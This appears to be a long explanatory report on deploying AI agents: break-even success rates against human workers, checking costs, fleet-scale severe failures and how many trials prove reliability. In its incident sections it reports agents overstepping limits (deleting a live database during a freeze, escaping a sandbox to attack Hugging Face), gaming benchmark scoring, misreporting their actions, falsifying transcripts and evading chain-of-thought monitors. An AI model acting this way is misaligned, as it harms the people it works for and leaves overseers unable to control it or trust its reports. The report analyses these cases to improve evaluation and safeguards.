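| Cost of a failure (L) | $15 | $200 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a check (c) | $2 | $4 | $50 |
| Cost of a person (w) | $4 | $9 | $300 |
| Cost of the agent (a) | $0.25 | $1 | $10 |
| Person's error rate (q) | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
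| Success rate above which the agent beats the person | 73% | 94% | 99.2% |
| Success rate above which checks stop paying | 83% | 97.5% | 99.94% |

The phone-case seller saves $3.75 in wages on every refund, enough to cover one $15 mistake in every four refunds. Companies can therefore hand over low-stakes work at modest success rates. For supplier payments, the wage saving is tiny compared with the loss from a mistake, so the agent has to be nearly as accurate as the person.

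An agent can be cheaper than a person and still not be good enough to leave unchecked. One that gets 96% of the larger refunds right is cheaper than a clerk, but having a clerk check its work is cheaper still.

(If w − a is larger than L, the formula approves an agent that always fails. That means either that the job isn't worth paying a person to do or, more likely, that L leaves out the value of getting it done.)

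### How often people get it wrong

Human error rates vary widely, even within one kind of work. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), TIGTA, the watchdog for the US tax agency, listened to 200 recorded calls to the agency's phone lines. Staff gave inaccurate information in 14 of them, or 7%. In all, 52 calls fell short on quality, some because of long holds or dropped connections. If the clerk in the table had a 7% error rate, the agent would need to get only 89% of the larger refunds right to beat the clerk.

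Error rates in data entry depend on whether you count fields or people's records. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that staff at four research sites got between 0.02% and 2.12% of fields wrong, but between 8% and 44% of the people in the study had at least one error in their records. An agent that completes 90% of records without a mistake would look very poor compared with the error rates for fields, but quite good compared with those for people's records.

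Human error rates vary even more for copying data out of existing documents. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* found six errors in 1,100 items that staff took from hospital charts, or 0.5%, and cites a rate of 10% for work that used an intermediate paper form. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a rate of about 30% for one person extracting data from published studies, with any small discrepancy counted as an error. A company would do better to measure its own staff's accuracy than to rely on a published figure.

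### Is matching people enough?

An agent that makes more mistakes than a person can still be worth using if it is cheaper. Two common arguments for a stricter standard are scale and liability. A faulty agent may handle every case and repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a careless clerk mishandles only their own cases. And a person or company generally remains responsible for the results of work handed to an AI.

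The third is that the public tolerates errors less from machines than from people. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) describes how McDonald's shut down its AI drive-through ordering after videos of its mistakes went viral, including one in which it added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. A restaurant might fire an employee who made that mistake, but it would still hire people to take orders.

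Customers may also dislike dealing with an agent even when it solves their problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. An agent handled standard enquiries while workers supervised it and stepped in when necessary. Chats became shorter and about as many customers came back with the same problem, but ratings for these enquiries fell substantially. A shop that counted only resolved cases would have missed this drop in ratings. The system is more than two years old, so today's agents may do better.

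The reply to all three arguments is that bad publicity, legal claims and annoyed customers are costs that belong in L. If an agent's wrong refund costs the shop $400 and a clerk's costs $200, the success rate the agent needs to beat the clerk rises from 94% to 97%. A further safety margin would count the same costs twice, and customers would face the clerks' mistakes until the agent met it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a related argument, that evaluators should judge the net safety of a person and an AI together instead of setting an accuracy threshold for the AI alone. But its argument concerns an AI that advises or audits, whose errors mostly differ from the person's, so it doesn't support the case for an agent working alone.

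The reply works well for publicity and liability, whose costs a company can at least try to estimate. It works less well for scale, because the loss per error depends on how many other errors happen at the same time. A thousand identical errors in one week can do more damage than a thousand spread over several years.

### What checking costs

As agents get faster and cheaper, human checking comes to take up most of the time and money spent on using them. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes and cost $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced drafts about 90 times as fast as the experts, but with reviews and the redoing of unsatisfactory drafts included, the whole process was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Better models need less redoing, but Lijo calculates that as long as an expert reviews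 every draft, even a flawless model as fast as GPT-5 would make the process only 3.6 times as fast. The review times come from experts grading drafts for the study, so reviews in an ordinary office could be quicker or slower.

AI drafts don't always save time, even on short jobs. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages, in which doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. People also can't review more work just because agents produce more, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out about software.

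The break-even success rate falls as reviews get more expensive. If a failure costs $10,000 and a review costs $86 and catches 80% of failures, checking stops paying at a success rate of 98.9%. If the same review cost $10, it would stop paying only at 99.9%. Expensive reviews therefore make unsupervised work more attractive to companies even when the agents haven't improved. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for high-stakes work, monitoring an agent may cost so much that it is cheaper to have a person do the job.

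Better-targeted checks would cut these costs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates reviews of US food-benefit decisions before the state pays out. It assumes that a reviewer takes 10 minutes to search one part of a case and finds the errors there half the time, whereas following up a specific discrepancy flagged by an AI takes 5 minutes and corrects 80% of real errors. In the simulation, choosing cases by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The catch rates are guesses, but the combined approach remains cheaper across a wide range of other rates. The AI can't flag income that an applicant never mentioned. Agents can also help target checks by referring doubtful cases to people. Wang and colleagues' study of long-running agents cites two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same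 reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

Making actions reversible lowers the break-even rate by reducing L. If the shop can cancel a wrong $200 refund within a day and lose only $20, the rate falls from 97.5% to 75%. The lower rate applies only if somebody notices the mistake within that day.

### How much a check catches

The 80% catch rate in these examples is about right for factory inspection. Judi See found in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* that 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts caught 85% of defective items, compared with an industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of good parts. If clerks rejected correct work at the same rate and each false alarm cost $10 to sort out, a $4 check would cost over $7 on average, and the break-even rate for the $200 refund would fall to about 95%.

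Review of AI output can be equally good. *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note.

Reviewers do much worse when they defer to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw wrong AI answers to difficult questions also adopted them more than half the time.

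A catch rate of 20% lowers the break-even success rate for the $200 refund to 90%, but it doesn't make the agent any safer to leave unsupervised. At a 92% success rate, each refund costs an average of $16 without a check and $16.80 with a check that catches 20% of failures. Dropping that check would save 80 cents per refund, while restoring its catch rate to 80% would save $9.60.

Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Long periods of monitoring make this worse, according to research that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. The break-even rate therefore falls as the agent's success rate rises, and the agent may reach it partly because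 the clerks are missing more of its mistakes. A shop can measure its clerks' catch rate by adding refunds it knows are wrong to their queue, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Where the formula fails

Often nobody knows L. A company can then turn the formula round and calculate how costly a failure would have to be for checking to pay:

L = c / (d(1 − p))

If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, and a check costs $4 and catches 80% of failures, checking breaks even when the average failure costs $500. The shop only needs to judge whether its average loss per failure is above $500, without working out the exact amount.

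Lijo applies the same idea to an experiment with management consultants. On a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, unaided consultants were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer could be fixed in less than about 47 minutes, and few clients would expect to undo bad strategic advice that quickly.

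Even when L is known, the person deciding whether to check may not bear all of it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models workers whose own losses from a failure differ from their employer's. If a clerk does all the checking but bears only $20 of a $200 loss, the clerk's break-even success rate is 75%, while the shop's is 97.5%. At any rate in between, the clerk is better off not checking, but the shop is better off if the clerk checks.

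Companies have the same conflict with outsiders. If an agent wrongly refuses an $80 refund, the customer loses $80 and the shop may lose nothing. A shop that counts only its own losses could therefore accept an agent that refuses too often. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to grow because the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it. Companies that deploy unverified agents keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the losses they cause others, which would in effect correct the L those companies use.

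The formula also assumes that every failure costs the same, no matter how many there are. US food benefits are an exception. Chohlas-Wood explains that from October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of its total benefit costs. An error that leaves the state well below 6% doesn't trigger this charge, but one that brings it to 6% could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some failures are also too severe to average, because the company might not survive the first one.

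## Rare, severe failures

A success rate counts every failure the same, whatever it costs. Suppose two refund agents each get 99.9% of cases right. The first agent's failures are all underpayments of about $5. Nine in ten of the second agent's failures are too, but in the tenth it emails the shop's customer list to a stranger, which costs the shop $500,000. A manager who tries each agent on 500 refunds will probably see no difference between them.

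Engineers compare such cases by calculating risk:

risk = probability of a failure × severity of the failure

Counting both kinds of failure, the first agent costs the shop half a cent per refund on average, and the second costs about $50. Nearly all of that $50 comes from one refund in 10,000. If the developer fixed the second agent's underpayments, its success rate would rise to 99.99%, but its risk would hardly change.

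This calculation also has a drawback: it counts one loss of $500,000 the same as 100,000 losses of $5, although only the large loss might bankrupt a small shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats its safety score as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

### Small probabilities in a large fleet

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day, and a severe failure happens once in 10,000 tasks. Together the agents do 100,000 tasks a day, so they produce ten severe failures a day, or 3,650 a year. But each agent fails severely only once every 100 days on average. A company that tried out one agent for a month before buying the rest would have a 74% chance of seeing no severe failure.

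To get down to one severe failure a year, the fleet would have to fail severely on only one task in 36.5 million. A business with a single agent would reach the same yearly total at one in 36,500. The model's developer may therefore need a much stricter standard than any one customer does, because its fleet includes every customer's agents.

### Targets that depend on severity

Other industries set a separate limit for each level of harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels", and a system must meet a higher level if a dangerous failure would have worse consequences. For equipment that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives only the lower figure.) Each step down in level allows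 ten times as many failures. In aviation, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, with looser limits for less serious failures.

For the fleet above, one severe failure in 100,000 tasks would mean one a day, while one in a billion would mean one every 27 years. A company can use the method behind these numbers, deciding how often it could tolerate each kind of harm and working back to a rate. It can't just copy the numbers, because a task is neither a flight hour nor a use of a shutdown valve. The table calculates rates for the same fleet from invented tolerances.

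| Failure | Tolerable frequency | Tolerable rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| Refund wrong by a few dollars | 1,000 a day | 1 in 100 |
| Refund wrong by hundreds of dollars | 10 a day | 1 in 10,000 |
| One customer's data sent to another | Once a month | 1 in 3 million |
| Permanent loss of the customer database | Once in 100 years | 1 in 3.65 billion |

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written for a US government standards centre, recommends guidelines of this kind for agents. It also recommends copying aviation's incident reporting system, in which people report failures anonymously so that the whole industry can learn from them.

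IEC 61508 also applies its levels to the protective system, not to everything that system protects. A plant can tolerate a mediocre temperature controller if the emergency valve is very dependable. Similarly, a company can put the strict requirement on a simple program that blocks oversized refunds. If the agents attempt ten such refunds a day and the company can tolerate one a year, the program can let through at most one attempt in 3,650. Building a program that reliable is far easier than making the agents 3,650 times safer.

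Aviation's way of reaching its targets works less well for AI agents. Aircraft designers combine systems that fail independently. If two such systems each fail once in 32,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Two copies of the same AI model share weaknesses, so a company can't multiply their failure rates to work out how often both will fail.

### Replit's deleted database

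In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent by having it develop software. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything in the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that it nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it anyway.

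In a success rate, the deletion would have counted as one failed task, the same as a misplaced button. The false statement about recovery might not have counted at all, although it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. The Stack quoted Replit's description of its rollback feature, which covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

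### The Hugging Face intrusion

The second incident, in July 2026, involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. Each agent was supposed to work on its own problem in isolation, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without authorisation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached its internal systems and obtained some private data. About a week later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

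The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the problems. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scorer to reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the benchmark could have counted these runs as successes, and a higher score would have hidden the worst conduct in the test.

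METR's investigation was brief and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the overall account, which agrees with OpenAI's.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught its next problem before release, and in September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using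 outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

In this case, nobody outside the company had delegated work to the model yet, and the success rate had probably gone up. Anyone choosing a model by how many tasks it completed would have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra. If they had relied on the model's own reports of what it had done, even that count could have been too high.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had by contrast improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. So conduct can improve in one version and get worse in the next, even while capability rises in both. Counting severe misconduct separately, as OpenAI did here, makes such a reversal visible.

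### Mistakes and unauthorised conduct

An agent makes a mistake when it tries to do what the principal asked and gets it wrong, for example by refunding the wrong order. Its conduct is unauthorised when it does something the principal has not permitted, even if that helps complete the task. Unauthorised conduct isn't always severe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

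The Replit deletion is hard to classify. The agent broke an explicit instruction, but it may have lost track of the freeze. It later wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. The Hugging Face case is clearer because some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task and then joined it, while others recognised the same thing and refused.

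The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI.

Unauthorised conduct is a reliability problem because the principal can't depend on an agent that exceeds its permissions, however good its work is. Such conduct tends to have particular triggers, so it is harder to predict from an average rate than scattered mistakes are. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning also tried riskier strategies.

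Suppose the severe failures in the fleet of 1,000 agents come only from impossible tasks, which make up one task in 10,000, and every copy of the model misbehaves when it gets one. The fleet still has ten severe failures on an average day. If a supplier then changes its website and makes 5% of tasks impossible, the fleet has 5,000 severe failures in a day. If failures were random, a count that high would be practically impossible.

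A company that knows what triggers a failure has something to fix, as with the steady agent, whose failures all occurred on certain kinds of request. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping. A company could also give its agents an easy way to report that a job can't be done, and avoid penalising them for using it.

Agents can also influence one another. One agent at OpenAI hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Multiplying the number of agents by an individual failure rate doesn't account for this influence, because each agent's failure rate depends on what the others are doing.

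An agent can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. That is encouraging, though with the same reduction the fleet would still have a severe failure every ten days. A rate measured in one setup may also be far off in another, so a company should test an agent with the tools and instructions it will have at work.

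An agent may also behave better in a test than in use if it can tell what the test rewards. And a record that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence if the agent can influence the record. OpenAI watches for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. It found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when researchers told it to try. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

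### Making failures less severe

A company that can't make severe failures rarer can make them cheaper. If it can tolerate an average loss of $1 per task from a certain kind of failure, then

tolerable failure rate = $1 / cost of one failure

If a company can accept an average loss of $1 per task, a failure that costs $500,000 can happen at most once in 500,000 tasks, which requires a success rate of 99.9998%. If the company limits the damage to $5,000 per failure, the required rate falls to 99.98%, and at $50 it is only 98%. Cutting the cost of each failure to a hundredth reduces the average loss as much as making failures a hundred times rarer, and it is often easier.

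The easiest method is often to withhold access that the agent doesn't need. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating the databases that its agent uses for development from the live ones. Replit's chief executive said that this would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent can still delete a test database by mistake, but the customer loses only test data. Some jobs, however, need the dangerous permission. For example, an agent that clears out old customer records has to be able to delete customer records.

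Spending caps work similarly, but their effect depends on what they cover. A cap of $200 per refund doesn't stop an agent from paying the same customer 50 times. A daily cap of $500 per agent would stop that, but 1,000 agents with the same fault could still pay out $500,000 in a day. Only a cap on the whole fleet limits that loss, but it will also hold up legitimate refunds on an unusually busy day. No spending cap prevents an agent from wrongly refusing refunds, since a refusal costs the shop nothing at the time.

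Backups and undo functions reduce the loss from a failure. Princeton University considers them especially important when no person checks an action before it takes effect. With hourly backups, a company loses at most an hour's work, plus the time it takes to restore the system. But the agent must not be able to delete the backups, and somebody has to notice the damage while a good copy still exists. If a company keeps backups for seven days but takes eight to notice that an agent is corrupting records, every remaining copy is damaged. Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall private data that a stranger has read, and cancelling a payment doesn't help if the recipient has withdrawn the money.

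Stopping the agents quickly also limits the damage. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The fleet of 1,000 agents would complete about 2,000 tasks in that time. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it calculated this with hindsight, after improving how well the monitor detects the kinds of behaviour involved.

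All these limits work better against mistakes than against unauthorised conduct. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that its agents escaped from, but the agents found previously unknown flaws. A program that wrongly allows one oversized refund in 3,650 may be good enough if the attempts are accidental. It is much less safe if an agent keeps trying different requests until one gets through, or shares a successful one with the rest of the fleet.

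More capable models make this worse. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A refund agent has little reason to try this, and most companies can probably rely on their caps for work like refunds. But a cap that worked on last year's model may fail on its replacement, so a company that accepted a lower success rate because of the cap should retest both the cap and the success rate when it changes models.

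## How many trials it takes to establish a success rate

A company has to run trials to find out whether its agent has reached the break-even success rate. Suppose a shop gives its refund agent 50 test refunds and the agent gets them all right. An agent that failed 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 50 right, so the shop can't yet conclude that its agent meets the 97.5% break-even rate for the $200 refund.

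### Trials without a failure

If an agent fails at a rate e and the trials are independent, its chance of getting n trials right in a row is (1 − e)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below e, the shop needs enough trials that an agent failing at that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when e is small, ln(1 − e) is about −e. Failures during the test raise the number of trials:

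| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

Of the three jobs in the earlier break-even table, phone-case refunds would need 17 error-free trials to show that checks are no longer worth their cost, the larger refunds 119 and supplier payments 4,792. Low-stakes work is therefore easy to hand over and also needs few trials to test.

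A small number of trials can't rule out a substantial failure rate, even if the agent succeeds in all of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, calculates that 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 with a rate of up to 5.8%. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs, but those runs alone don't rule out a failure rate above 10% on any given one of those tasks.

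An agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on 0.5% of refunds, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 refunds without a failure only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its failure rate can be no higher than about one refund in 1,340.

If a shop extends its test from 299 trials to 473 whenever an agent fails once, and then applies the one-failure rule, its chance of approving an agent with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Testing many agents and keeping whichever passes is worse. If ten agents all fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The shop should fix the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the results.

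### Running the same task again

A shop that runs each of its 60 test refunds five times gets less evidence than it would from 300 different refunds, because an agent that has just got a refund right is more likely than usual to get the same one right again. For the steady agent, which always succeeds or always fails on a given kind of request, the repeat runs add no evidence.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the proportion of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The earlier formula for correlated votes also applies here, dividing the total number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the shop's 300 runs count as about 100. If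 all 300 succeeded, the shop could claim a failure rate below roughly 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would support. More runs per task would hardly help, because at this correlation 60 tasks never count as more than 120 independent trials.

The correlation can be higher than that. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming benchmark. At those values, the shop's 300 runs would count as between 63 and 89 independent runs. A shop whose agent never fails can't estimate the correlation from its own results, because they don't vary. It would do better to collect 300 different refunds and run each one once.

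Repetition is more useful for finding severe failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models on 20 customer service and IT tasks and checked the database after each run for irreversible damage outside the task's scope. No model did damage on every run of any task. In one task, the agent had to wait for an advisory board to approve a change, and Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the failure 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The correlation for damage was only about 0.21, although that estimate rests on the few tasks where damage occurred.

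A company needs to test its agent on many different tasks to estimate its overall success rate, and to run the most dangerous tasks many times to find out whether the agent ever does something severely harmful.

### When the grading is wrong

If a grader marks 2% of correct refunds as wrong, a perfect agent will score 98%, and no number of trials can show that it reaches 99%. If a grader misses half of the failures, 299 trials with no recorded failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%.

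*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an audit by Amazon researchers had found errors in them. The audit, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), describes a customer whose flight was delayed but who didn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allowed compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other answer keys accepted only one order of actions when several were valid.

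Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped airline scores at roughly 70%. On their corrected version, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. The corrected version also added missing details to many tasks, such as which of two credit cards the customer wanted to use, so part of this gain probably came from clearer instructions.

Corrections to a benchmark can miss errors. *SALUS* (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The benchmark's team later revised some of its tasks but left 47 of those 68 unchanged. Some tasks may have no answer that experts accept. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found that pairs of experts agreed only 57.8% of the time on the disputed answers in a data-processing benchmark, and its developers removed those items.

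Graders also pass bad work. *Veritas* (2026) found that on 24 airline tasks in τ-bench's successor, the grader could not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused. A grader that read only the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal.

These errors matter far more at high success rates, which is one of METR's reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon. Three broken tasks in a set of 228 would lower a true success rate of 50% only to 49.3%, but they would make a 99% success rate impossible to observe, because they are 1.3% of the tasks. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for.

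A company can reduce the problem by having someone read every run that the grader failed, since there are few of them at a 99% success rate. Finding bad work that the grader passed takes more effort, because it could be anywhere in the other 99% of runs.

### When the evidence expires

A test result applies to the model, tools and mix of work that were tested. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for agents depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing them can substantially change the guarantees.

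The most obvious change is a new version of the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a similar case, in which a programmer fixes a fault in ordinary software. The fix might introduce a worse fault, and the only way they saw to become confident that it hadn't was to run the program for a long time without a failure. A new model changes far more than a single fix does, and the trained Qwen model did worse on 28 digital bank tasks even though its average improved.

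Changing the tools can matter just as much. The Kimi-K2 agent almost stopped working when its tools switched from JSON to XML, even though the model was the same.

The mix of requests can change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of ordinary refunds and 10% of refunds for split shipments, and split shipments make up 5% of requests. Its overall failure rate is just under 1%. If the shop opens a second warehouse and split shipments rise to 20% of requests, the rate becomes 2.4%. A shop that recorded its results by kind of request can recalculate the rate for the new mix, but one that kept only the average has to test again.

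Finally, the developer may have trained the model on the test tasks. Raj and colleagues cite success rates of about 77% for leading models on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and 36% on a version with continually updated problems. Some of that gap may be because the newer problems are harder. A model is less likely to have been trained on a shop's private refund records, provided the shop doesn't give them to the developer for training.

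### The limit on proving very high reliability

Even with perfect grading and no changes, some success rates are too high to show by testing. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much an observer learns from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program's reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

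t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the program has an even chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. An agent that has handled 1,000 refunds without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and a one in eleven chance of getting through the next 10,000. An observer who wanted even odds that a program would run for a billion hours without a failure, the scale of the aviation target, would first have to watch it run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

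Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one military control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by less than a factor of four.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. More common failures take fewer miles to test. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same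 claim about injuries.

AI agents can do test tasks much faster than cars can cover miles, and thousands of copies can work at once. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheap computing had already made much longer tests possible for ordinary software. Once tests are that long, doubts about the test setup and the grader limit what anyone can claim. Littlewood and Strigini also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

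For refunds, the number of test cases may be the tighter limit. If a clerk needs ten minutes to prepare each test refund with a known correct outcome, preparing 299 takes about 50 hours and preparing 300,000 takes 50,000 hours.

### Partial ways round the limit

A company usually starts with some opinion of how reliable its agent is. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage, when nobody would develop one without first taking many precautions. Suppose a company is sure that its agent fails either 0.1% or 1% of the time. If it thinks the two rates equally likely, 299 trials without a failure cut the chance of the higher rate to 6%. If earlier evidence had made the lower rate four times as likely as the higher one, the same trials cut that chance to under 2%.

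This helps only if the earlier evidence is good. According to the same post, strong claims remain hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for relying on a developer's past successes, again starting with no opinion. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company that has had ten good model upgrades in a row should still expect about a one in twelve chance that the next is bad. They note that no convincing measure exists of how similar new software is to old, so even this estimate may be too optimistic.

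A company can also test the situations most likely to cause severe failures. In the earlier fleet example, severe failures came only from impossible tasks, which made up one task in 10,000. If an agent attempts 299 different impossible tasks without a severe failure, it probably fails severely on fewer than 1% of them, which is fewer than one task in a million overall. Random testing would need about three million tasks to show the same thing. Targeted testing covers only the triggers that the company knows about and whose frequency it has estimated.

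Kaur (2026) makes a similar point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a test provokes harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single trial without harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when harm occurs one time in a thousand. These figures are illustrative, but the difference between the two rates matters because a test that provoked harm from both models 90% of the time would give no evidence about which one the company had.

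For some properties, formal proof can replace trials. A shop might prove that its payment program never sends more than the recorded price of an order, and that proof would cover every refund the agent could attempt. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real one. If the database holds the wrong price, the program can overpay even if the proof is correct.

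Finally, the shop can gather evidence from supervised work. If clerks approve 1,000 refunds a day and record every error they find, the shop will have 2,995 refunds in three days and 300,000 in ten months, all from its current mix of real customers. It needs more refunds if the clerks miss some failures. If they catch 80% of failures, for example, the shop needs 373 refunds without a recorded error, instead of 299, to show a 99% success rate.

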